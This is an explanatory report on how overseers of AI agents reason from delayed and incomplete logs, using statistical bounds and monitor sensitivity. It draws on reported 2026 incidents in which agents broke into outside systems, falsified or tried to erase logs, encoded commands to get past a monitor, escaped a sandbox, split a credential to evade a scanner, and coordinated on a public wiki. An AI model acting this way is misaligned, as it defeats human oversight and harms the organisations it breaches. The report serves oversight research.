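# Overseeing AI agents through delayed and incomplete logs, and how confident mistakes arise

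## What do overseers of AI agents see, and what must they infer?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Overseeing an agent means checking what it did and stepping in where necessary. Overseers read records of the agent's work afterwards and rarely watch it live. These records are usually incomplete, so overseers have to infer the rest.

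*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and passes back the results. A single request can set off many turns of this loop. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that measures coding agents, found a median of one user request and 23 tool calls per session. The average was about 92 tool calls, and the 99th percentile was 1,262.

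### The path of a record

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. On its ninth step, the agent calls a script that runs the tests and also empties a database. The developer's manager looks at a dashboard the next day. The public documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is detailed enough for us to trace the record of such a step from the action to the manager.

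The record begins as telemetry, which means the records a running system sends out about itself, such as logs, traces, counts and alerts. A log is a list of events, and a trace joins the timed steps of one request into a tree. As Anthropic explains in its guide for developers, Claude Code exports no telemetry to the operator until someone switches the export on. Even then the default export is an outline. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for the same program, gives a separate setting for each kind of content:

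| Part of the step | Default export | Export with content switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, model and duration | Yes | Yes |
| Token counts (amount of text processed) | Yes, though failed requests may lack them | Same |
| The user's instruction | Length only | Text |
| The shell command | No | Yes |
| The tool's output | No | Yes, up to a limit of 60 KB by default |

For the ninth step, the default entry shows that a shell command ran and how long it took, but not the name of the script. Anthropic redacts such details because prompts and tool outputs can contain passwords or customer data. It advises operators to leave the content settings off unless they have approved their logging systems to store such material.

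A transcript, the step-by-step record of one agent run, is much fuller. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a transcript's parts as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' outputs. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts, and it may not reflect everything that drives the action.

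Claude Code next holds the entries in memory and sends them off the machine in batches, with logs and traces going every five seconds and metrics every 60 seconds. These intervals are the first part of the lag, the time between an agent's action and an overseer learning of it. If something kills the process before it sends a batch, the entries in memory are lost. If the receiving server is unreachable, Claude Code drops the entries, by default without raising an error in the application, and the agent keeps working.

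Many engineers want agents to keep working when logging fails. In an account published by CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, engineers who run agents in production recommend that tool calls never wait for the logging server. If that server goes down, they lose telemetry but the service keeps running. This makes oversight harder, because the agent can keep acting during a period that has no record.

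Losses at this stage can last for months. OpenAI (2026) reported that when its engineers split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025, they left out a setting that one of the new services needed to publish audit logs, which record administrative changes in customers' accounts. Events from that service went missing. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring of the log system, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. It learned of the problem in February 2026, when customers complained, and then fixed the setting in a little over two hours.

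The missing entries covered 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys. A customer who searched the logs in January for new access keys could have found none and had no sign that anything was wrong. OpenAI tried to rebuild the entries from other databases, but the field that identified who had made each change was stored nowhere else, and for six event types only the latest update to each item was recoverable. These were administrative logs, not agent transcripts, but agent telemetry passes through the same kind of system.

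Entries that arrive can lose their order. Claude Code numbers interactions within each process rather than each session, so the count goes back to one after a restart. If a crash destroys the last few entries before the restart, the numbering has no gap. Times can be missing too. The transcripts behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, had approximate start and end times but none for single actions. Storage systems also delete old entries on a schedule, although some laws require certain logs to be kept for a minimum period.

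Overseers may also have to infer which log entries belong together. Claude Code labels events with the credential that an application uses to reach Anthropic, so when thousands of customers use one application, their agents' actions all carry the same identity unless the developer adds each customer's own. Anthropic's research on how people use agents had a related limit. Anthropic could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but in traffic from its public programming interface it had to analyse each tool call in isolation and could not join the calls into longer sequences.

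How much an operator sees can depend on where the user starts a session. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, sessions that users start on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata, regardless of the administrator's content policy, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

All of these losses lower coverage, the share of the relevant agent activity that the available records contain. Coverage depends on which activity is relevant. A log of tool names may record every time the agent used the shell but not which files it deleted.

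People also usually read only part of the log. The engineers in the CNCF account run hundreds of sessions a day. A program checks each finished trace for long duration, high cost, repeated calls and similar signs, and people read only the sessions it flags. A program that reads telemetry and flags behaviour for attention is called a monitor, and it is usually another AI model. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases of a behaviour that it flags. Checks for cost and repetition are good at finding stuck agents. The script that emptied the database was one short command that ended without an error, so it would probably pass all of the program's checks.

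Some operators also store or examine only a sample. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an automated analysis of 2,184 of the 25,000 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across several tests. A sample of just under nine percent may be enough to study common failures, but it would be a poor way to look for a rare one.

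The manager may end up reading a summary by an analysis agent, an AI agent that searches, classifies and summarises other agents' transcripts. Readers will miss anything the summary omits unless they open the transcript, and reading it is hard work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can meaningfully review them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, so it supports the general worry better than any particular estimate of how much reviewers miss. A reviewer's calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. About nine in ten of the claims a well-calibrated reviewer makes with 90% confidence turn out to be true.

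### Observability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has an exact version of the overseer's problem. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960 for linear systems. In the simplest case, the state is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, which changes according to *x′ = Ax*, and the sensor outputs are *y = Cx*. The system is observable exactly when the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA²*, …, *CAⁿ⁻¹*, stacked into a single matrix, have rank *n*. This means that no two different states give the same outputs over time.

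The state of a cart rolling along a track at constant speed consists of two numbers, position and velocity. With a position sensor, the stack has rank 2, and two successive positions are enough to calculate the velocity. If the cart has only a speedometer, the rank is 1. Two carts that start ten metres apart and roll at the same speed then give identical readings forever, so better analysis of the readings cannot tell them apart.

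Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" and use it more loosely, to mean how well they can work out a program's condition from its telemetry. Kálmán's test requires the system's equations, which nobody has for an AI agent, so observability in software is a matter of degree. Developers also decide in advance what their programs record, so answering a question nobody foresaw may require new code to collect the data.

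One part of the mathematics does carry over, the question of whether a different history could have produced the same record. In Claude Code's default export, a command that emptied a database and a command that listed some files can leave matching entries, each showing a shell command that ran for two seconds without an error. However carefully overseers read these entries, they need another record to tell the two commands apart.

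### What the agent did, what it changed, and why

To learn what an agent did, an overseer needs its tool calls in order, with their full inputs. The transcript normally has these, though METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified a few of their tool-call records.

The best evidence of an action's effects is usually in the systems it touched. A transcript contains the command and whatever text came back. The script in the example might print only that all tests passed, while the deletion would be in the database's own log. Joining the two logs takes preparation. Anthropic notes that when tracing is on, Claude Code passes each shell command an identifier that can link the command's records to the agent's trace. It does not pass on its export settings, so a program that the agent launches sends nothing to the operator's log server unless someone has configured that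 program separately.

The manager would find it harder to establish why the agent ran the script. That would require the instruction, the files and messages the model had read by then, and the chain of thought. A remark in the chain of thought that the database is a disposable copy would be evidence of an honest error rather than a deliberate act, but not proof. Reid and colleagues regard it as well established that a chain of thought can differ from the strategy the model acts on. They still rate chains of thought among the best tools available, partly because the model cannot reach the answer on some tasks without writing certain steps down.

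Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. They also cite research in which agents misreported what their tools returned or wrote reports that concealed failures. An agent's final message that it has fixed the test is therefore a claim to check against the other records.

These kinds of evidence cannot replace one another. A complete database log can show that the rows were deleted without recording the request that led to the deletion, while a frank and detailed chain of thought may describe an action that failed.

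### Runs with many agents

An agent can delegate part of its task to other agents. If one program starts them all, their records can stay together. Claude Code, for example, puts a subagent's steps under the tool call that launched it and labels them with the subagent's identifier, so the whole delegation forms one trace.

That arrangement works only when one agent launches another. Agents can also influence each other through a shared file, a message or a code repository, and then no parent connects their traces. For example, one agent might read a web page and write in a shared file that the old customer records are obsolete. An hour later, another agent might read the file and delete the records. The first agent's log would contain nothing alarming, and the second's would show a sensible response to a note from an unknown writer. An investigator would need both logs, the file's history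 and synchronized clocks.

Reid and colleagues describe a general pattern in which planning and deliberation spread across many agents and handoffs, so no single log captures the full chain of reasoning, even when every agent's own log is complete and readable. They also describe a case in which an operator stops a supervising agent and its log ends neatly, but its subagents keep running unseen. METR had about 1,200 agents to account for in the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them.

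### Confident mistakes and known ignorance

Missing records can mislead overseers who don't notice the gap. Two managers might read the same default export of the run that emptied the database. One concludes that the agent ran some commands, fixed the test and changed nothing else. The other notices that the export does not include the commands and concludes that their effects are unknown. Only the second manager has a reason to ask for the database log while it still exists.

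An overseer has a confident but mistaken picture when they believe something more firmly than the records warrant, even if the belief turns out to be true. If the script had left the database alone, the manager who assumed so would have been right only by luck, because the export would have looked the same either way.

Whether an overseer knows that something is missing from a log depends partly on whether the gap leaves a trace. Claude Code adds a marker when it cuts a long output short and a placeholder when it withholds a prompt, so a reader can see those gaps. Entries lost from memory when a process dies leave no such mark.

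## How much can incomplete logs establish?

An overseer can often count the agent runs that left no log, because a job scheduler or a bill from the model's provider lists every run that started. Suppose a company's agents completed 10,000 runs last month and logs survive for 9,000 of them. A monitor read all 9,000 logs and flagged no unauthorized data deletions. How common such deletions could have been across all 10,000 runs depends mostly on why the other 1,000 logs are missing and what share of deletions the monitor would have caught.

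### Why logs go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Data are missing completely at random when the loss is unrelated to anything about the run. For example, a faulty network link might drop one log in ten regardless of what the agent was doing. The surviving logs are then a random sample of all the runs. The overseer has less data, but the rate of deletions recorded in the logs will be right on average.

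Data are missing at random when the loss depends only on facts that the overseer still has. The name is confusing because the loss does follow a pattern. For example, long runs might lose their logs more often because they overflow a storage limit, while the scheduler still has the length of every run. Suppose 7,800 of 8,000 short runs have logs, and 39 of those logs (0.5%) show a deletion. Only 1,200 of 2,000 long runs have logs, and 60 of those logs (5%) show a deletion. Dividing the 99 deletions by the 9,000 logs gives a rate of 1.1%, which is too low because long runs have more deletions but are missing more of their logs. Applying each group's rate to all of its runs gives 40 short runs and 100 long runs with deletions, so a better estimate is 140 out of 10,000, or 1.4%.

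Data are missing not at random when the loss depends on what the overseer wants to measure, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, an agent that wipes a disk may also wipe its own unsent log. If 100 of 10,000 runs delete data, half of those destroy their logs, and 9,000 logs survive overall, the surviving logs contain 50 deletions. The overseer calculates a rate of 0.56% when the true rate is 1%.

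Agents may also tamper with records on purpose. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that automated graders would not notice cheating. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but this does not cover any attempts it missed. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the falsified tool-call records that METR found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outside evaluators could examine AI developers, describes those records too.

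Overseers cannot tell from the surviving logs alone which kind of loss has occurred. In the example with short and long runs, those logs would be identical even if all 800 unlogged long runs had deleted data. To find out, overseers need to know how the logging system fails.

### Worst-case bounds

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski began to work out what follows from data with missing outcomes, without assumptions about the missing part. Let *c* be the share of runs that have logs, *p* the rate of deletions among those runs and *q* the rate among the unlogged runs. The overall rate is *cp + (1 − c)q*. Nobody has seen the unlogged runs, so *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, and the overall rate must lie between *cp* and *cp + (1 − c)*.

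If 9,000 of 10,000 runs are logged and 50 of those logs show a deletion, the lower bound on the deletion rate is 0.5% and the upper bound is 10.5%. The gap equals the share of runs that weren't logged. More runs don't narrow it, so a company with a million runs and 90% coverage would have the same ten-point range.

Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this reasoning in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested. With no assumption about untested people, the possible infection rate in each place spanned at least 98 percentage points.

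Manski and Molinari also allowed for infected people who test negative, who correspond to harmful runs that a monitor reads but fails to flag. Applied to oversight, their formula gives the width of the range as *c(1 − f)u + (1 − c)v*, where *f* is the share of logged runs that the monitor flags, *u* is the width of the range of believable rates among the unflagged ones, and *v* is the same width for the unlogged runs. The formula treats every flag as correct. When coverage *c* is tiny, as it was with COVID-19 tests, the second term dominates and test accuracy hardly matters. An overseer with logs of nearly every run should instead worry first about what the monitor misses.

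### What a clean record rules out

When the monitor flags nothing, the observed rate is zero, but a rare behaviour might have stayed out of the logs by luck. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs contain no deletion is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is close to 3/*n*.

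If 9,000 logs contain no deletions, the upper limit on the deletion rate is 3/9,000, or 0.033%. If the rate were higher, the chance of finding no deletions in 9,000 logs would be less than one in twenty.

This calculation assumes a perfect monitor. A monitor with sensitivity *s* flags only a fraction *s* of deletions, so the chance that a given run produces a flag is *sp*, and the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). At 60% sensitivity, the 9,000 logs are equivalent to 5,400 logs checked by a perfect monitor, and the limit rises to 0.056%.

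A detection rate of 60% can result when a case has to pass through several stages, because losses accumulate. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, describes such a process. An AI monitor reads transcripts after the event, later filters can discard some of what it flags, and human reviewers judge the rest. If the monitor flags 90% of real deletions, the filters keep 80% of those, and the reviewers recognise 85% of the ones that reach them, the process catches about 61%.

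Both limits, 0.033% and 0.056%, apply to all 10,000 runs only if the unlogged runs resemble the logged ones. An overseer who assumes nothing about the 1,000 unlogged runs has to add them all to the upper limit, raising it to about 10%. Raising the monitor's sensitivity from 60% to 100% would lower that limit by only 0.02 percentage points.

The runs may also not be independent. Suppose the 9,000 runs consist of 90 tasks repeated 100 times each, and an agent behaves the same way every time it does a given task. The overseer then has 90 independent observations instead of 9,000, and the limit with a perfect monitor is about 3.3%. Runs by agents that exchange messages may not be independent either, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do.

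The formula needs the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of runs containing the behaviour that it flags. Some other accuracy figures sound relevant but are of little use. Manski and Molinari noticed that experts were putting the rate of false-negative COVID-19 tests at 30% or more without making clear whether they meant the share of infected people who test negative or the share of negative results that are wrong. These two numbers are very different when a behaviour is rare. If 10 of the 9,000 logged runs contain a deletion and the monitor catches six, it misses 40% of them, yet 99.96% of the unflagged runs are clean. A monitor that never flagged anything would score almost 99.9% on that second measure.

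### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from a monitor of the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It had examined tens of millions of trajectories (the full sequence of steps in one run) and found no cases at the highest level of severity, but it had found less severe ones, such as agents that encoded commands to get past a monitor or tried to upload files to the public internet.

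Ten million is a cautious reading of "tens of millions". With a perfect monitor and independent runs, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of three cases in ten million. The 0.1% of traffic that the monitor doesn't cover would be about 10,000 trajectories if they are of average size, so the worst-case limit is about one in a thousand. That is narrow for a worst-case bound, but it is more than 3,000 times the limit from the rule of three. The unmonitored traffic is also unlikely to be a random sample, because most of it comes from custom or local setups, whose users may have given their agents unusual tools or permissions.

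The March figure of 99.9% is a share of coding traffic, which is only part of what agents do inside OpenAI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI explained in the technical report that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads. The attack therefore does not show that the monitor missed a serious case or that the 99.9% figure was wrong.

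Someone who applied the 99.9% figure for coding agents to all of OpenAI's agents would still have been badly misled. It is hard to estimate by how much, because *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. If coding made up half of that activity and nothing else had a monitor, coverage would be about 50%, and the worst-case limit would rise from 0.1% to about 50%. The coding figure is also less certain than it was, because OpenAI wrote in August that before the incident it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage, which is a much weaker claim than 99.9%. The two statements may refer to different periods or ways of counting, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

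An operator's choice of what to count can also hide a gap in monitoring. In a pilot assessment cited by *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed calls by subagents entirely. An operator who counted only sessions started by people could report complete coverage of a coding tool even though its monitoring missed everything the subagents did.

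A clean record also applies only to the models that produced it. Even ten million clean runs by earlier models would put no limit on how often a new model escapes its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to restrict what it can reach). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, its sandbox should have stopped it from posting its results on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but the new one searched for an hour, found a vulnerability and posted the results.

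### Agreement with employee reports

All of these limits depend on the monitor's sensitivity, which OpenAI's March results did not measure. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. GovAI points out that this result "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior".

Suppose there are 100 real cases, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle. Employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases and eight of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is only 28%, but it looks excellent because it caught every case that employees reported and 18 others.

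Agreement with employees would measure a monitor's sensitivity if the cases employees noticed were representative of all cases. By the rule of three, a monitor that flagged all of 30 such cases would then have a sensitivity of at least about 90%, at 95% confidence. But employees are more likely to notice a deleted folder or a message in the wrong channel than an agent that quietly weakens a safety test. Their sample is therefore biased towards cases that are easy to see, many of which are probably also easy for an AI monitor to detect.

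Tests on past failures have a similar bias. Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. It then calculated that the improved monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Both results are good evidence that the monitors can now recognise failures like those OpenAI already knows about, but much weaker evidence of how the monitors would do on new kinds of failure.

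Synthetic attacks let researchers test a monitor without relying on cases that somebody noticed. Researchers write transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, feed them to the monitor and count how many it flags. GovAI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic use this method. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person, so the sensitivity of the whole process remains unknown. The attacks also need to be realistic. The long-running model once split an access credential into two disguised fragments and put them back together at runtime, so that a scanner never saw the whole credential. A test set of single suspicious commands would not measure how well a monitor detects such a sequence.

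### Narrowing the bounds

A manager could reasonably find a limit of 10% too loose to act on. Few companies would keep using agents if they believed that 1,000 runs in 10,000 had deleted data, but 1,000 missing logs would not be enough to make most of them believe it. Manski and Molinari concede that without assumptions the early COVID-19 data revealed almost nothing about the infection rate. They therefore add weak assumptions that most people would accept, and report the resulting range.

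Early in the pandemic, tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, the range of possible infection rates narrowed to between 0.1% and 51.7% for Illinois and between 0.3% and 51.0% for Italy. These ranges are still wide, but they were enough to show that the 12.5% death rate among Italy's confirmed cases overstated the fatality rate among everyone infected there, which could be at most 8.6%.

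The equivalent assumption for agents is that unlogged runs are no worse than logged ones. This is plausible if a company logs every run that can reach live data and skips some of the runs that cannot, but poor if logs disappear when agents crash machines. In that case the unlogged runs are probably worse, which raises the lower bound from *cp* to *p* and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) sets a limit on how much infection can affect who gets tested, a compromise between assuming no effect and allowing an effect of any size. Even the paper's weakest bounds were enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020.

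Applied to logs, the method limits how much a deletion can raise the odds that a run's log goes missing. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) If a deletion multiplies those odds by *k*, then the odds of a deletion are also *k* times as high among unlogged runs as among logged ones. The table applies this to the 9,000 clean logs, with a monitor of 60% sensitivity:

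| Effect of a deletion on the odds of losing the log | Upper limit on the overall rate | Runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056% | 6 |
| Up to 10 times higher | 0.11% | 11 |
| Up to 100 times higher | 0.58% | 58 |
| Up to 1,000 times higher | 3.6% | 362 |
| No limit | 10.05% | 1,005 |

The 10% limit is therefore reached only if deletions and missing logs are extremely strongly related. If deletions multiply the odds of log loss by ten, the limit only doubles. To use this doubled limit instead of 10%, an overseer has to show that deletions raise the odds no more than tenfold.

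Engineers could estimate how much a deletion raises the odds of a missing log by running 200 test agents that delete dummy data and 200 that do harmless work, then counting the missing logs. If 20 of the deleting runs and 10 of the harmless ones lost their logs, the odds would be about 2.1 times as high for the deleting runs. With samples of this size, the true ratio could be as high as 4.6, so "up to 10 times" would be a cautious assumption. The test would measure accidental losses, but not how often an agent that wanted to hide a deletion could remove its log.

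Engineers can also compare logged and unlogged runs on facts that survive for every run, such as its length, cost and the team that started it. Large differences would rule out the possibility that logs were lost completely at random, and the overseer could correct for them by weighting, as in the example with short and long runs. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the runs might still differ in something nobody recorded.

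Records from other systems can narrow the range without any assumption about why the logs are missing. If the database's own connection records show that 950 of the 1,000 unlogged runs never connected to it, only 50 could have deleted anything there, and the upper limit falls to about 0.55%. An audit of 300 randomly chosen unlogged runs that found no deletions would lower the limit to about 0.15%, with at least 90% confidence. The connection records have to show what the runs did, not just what their settings allowed. For example, the agents in the evaluation runs behind the Hugging Face attack had no direct internet access, but they got online through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages.

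Some decisions need a narrower range than others. If the company keeps hourly backups and can restore a deleted table in minutes, it might accept a limit of 0.58% and work on other problems. The same limit could be far too high for agents that hold the only credentials to customers' medical records, where 58 deletions a month would be a disaster. The company could keep those agents away from the records until it had logs for the missing runs or another way to check those runs.

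## What does delay do to an overseer's picture?

A late log is missing from the overseer's picture until it arrives. On Monday morning a manager may lack the records of half of Friday's agent runs, but have nearly all of them by Wednesday. Delay therefore leaves the biggest gaps in the most recent activity, where an overseer has the best chance of limiting any damage.

### From action to notice

Lag is the total time it takes for the system to record the agent's action, for a person or program to review the record, and for the reviewer to interpret it correctly. If the action affected people outside the company, their lag also includes the time the company takes to tell them.

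Recording is usually quick, and Claude Code sends its logs every five seconds, but the wait for a review can be much longer than it looks. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia, so the half hour starts only when the agent has finished. That can take many hours. Anthropic says the evaluation runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

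A monitor with the same rule as OpenAI's could have to review a run as long as Anthropic's. Suppose an agent steals a password ten minutes into a 34-hour run. The review can come half an hour after the run ends, so the overseer may not learn of the theft until 34 hours and 20 minutes after it happened. Cutting the review time from 30 minutes to one minute would barely help, but reviewing the run in hourly pieces would reduce the longest wait to about an hour and a half.

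A correct interpretation can take weeks. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July and spent six days there in total, according to METR. The Indian Express reports that one of them, Ajeya Cotra, said they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on their last day, in mid-August. Anthropic took more than a month to revise its first explanation of why its models had attacked real systems.

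### The Medicare portal

The best-documented example of a slow notice comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures and discovered a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, a government agency, runs this website, which publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance.

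Officials later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
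| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

Faster logging would have done little to shorten this delay. OpenAI had records of the run, but it found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had written the case up by 12 August at the latest, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send the email.

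OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff checked it once a day, and it also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The 84 days in that title run from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The interval is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

The email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, which was a mistake, or at least a claim that OpenAI later contradicted. On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reports on the apology, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI was therefore still correcting its interpretation almost seven weeks after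 it documented the breach. In the meantime, anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email had less reason to replace the portal's passwords.

### When the 2026 incidents came to light

Few other incidents have such precise dates. A blank cell in the table means that the date is unknown; the event may still have happened. Anthropic and Google both say they notified the organisations whose systems their models had broken into.

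| Incident | Occurred | Developer learned of it | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | | September |
| Anthropic: earliest of three break-ins disclosed together | April | By 30 July | | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | | By 18 September |
| OpenAI: agents' message board on a German wiki | From May | August or earlier | | 4 September |
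| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI: agents' message board in the Hugging Face attack | 7–13 July, possibly longer | | | By 26 August |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April.

Anthropic's January case was the earliest of the six incidents, but it became public after the April one. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company noticed them only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Someone following the news at the end of July would have dated the start of Anthropic's problem three months too late.

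A company's decisions can add considerably to the delay, as Google's case shows. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which both Google's and Anthropic's models got into real systems. It told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic published its case on 30 July, and Google confirmed its own about seven weeks later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

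In one of Gemini's three break-ins, Google's testers had asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in public online repositories. Google said the model had stopped in all three cases. The company saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If a developer follows that reasoning, public counts will omit any break-in that ended to its satisfaction.

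The German message board is harder to date. Agents that were supposed only to read the internet found a way to post on a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they shared answers and ways around restrictions. An ninh Thủ đô's *Nhóm tác nhân AI có liên hệ với OpenAI sử dụng wiki*, a Vietnamese news report, dates the first attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May, the first successful post on the German site to 24 May and the start of large-scale coordination to 16 June. Publication on 4 September came 80 to 116 days later, depending on which of these dates counts as the start.

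The evidence about what OpenAI knew is also weaker here than in the Medicare case. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts found by four outside researchers. The researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents partly because the agents identified themselves that way, and they believe OpenAI had already discovered the board. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI replied that it could not comment on a report it had not seen.

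### Why recent counts are too low

Delays like these distort any chart of incidents over time. At the end of July, a chart of OpenAI's monthly incidents would have shown no unauthorized access to Australian government websites in June. In mid-August, OpenAI's review identified activity affecting four such sites, though OpenAI judged that the agents had compromised nothing at one of them.

Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents every week. Its reviewers find five of them by the end of the same week and five more in each of the next three weeks. At the end of week 4, the manager's chart is based on these numbers:

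| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share known by now | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Incidents known by now | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Known incidents divided by share | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The third row seems to show that incidents have fallen by three quarters in a month, although nothing has changed. If the company introduced a new safety rule in week 2, the manager might well credit the rule with the improvement.

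The last row contains the standard correction. If *n* incidents from a given week are known so far, and reviewers normally know a share *F* of a week's incidents by that point, the estimated total is *n*/*F*. Epidemiologists use this method for disease cases that doctors report late, and insurers use it for accidents that have not yet led to a claim.

The manager has to estimate the shares from past incidents, but a simple tally of past delays overstates the share found quickly. By the end of week 4 the manager knows of 50 incidents. Reviewers found 20 of these, or 40%, in the week they happened, but the true share is 25%. The tally leaves out many recent incidents that take longer to find. Using 40% for week 4 gives an estimate of 12.5 incidents, so much of the false decline would remain.

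To avoid this, the manager can measure each stage of growth in the weekly counts, using only the weeks old enough to have reached it. The counts for weeks 1 to 3 each doubled, from five at the end of the week to ten a week later. The counts for weeks 1 and 2 then grew by half, to 15, and the count for week 1 then grew by a third, to 20. Multiplying 2 by 3/2 by 4/3 gives 4, so the manager can estimate a total of 20 from the five known incidents in week 4.

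Real counts vary by chance, and the correction magnifies that variation. If reviewers found three incidents in week 4 instead of five, the estimate would be 12, and if they found eight, it would be 32. If they found none, the estimate would be zero, which is far too confident. With 25% of incidents known by the end of the first week, the reasoning behind the rule of three would still give a 95% upper limit of 3/0.25, or 12 incidents, if incidents occur and are found independently.

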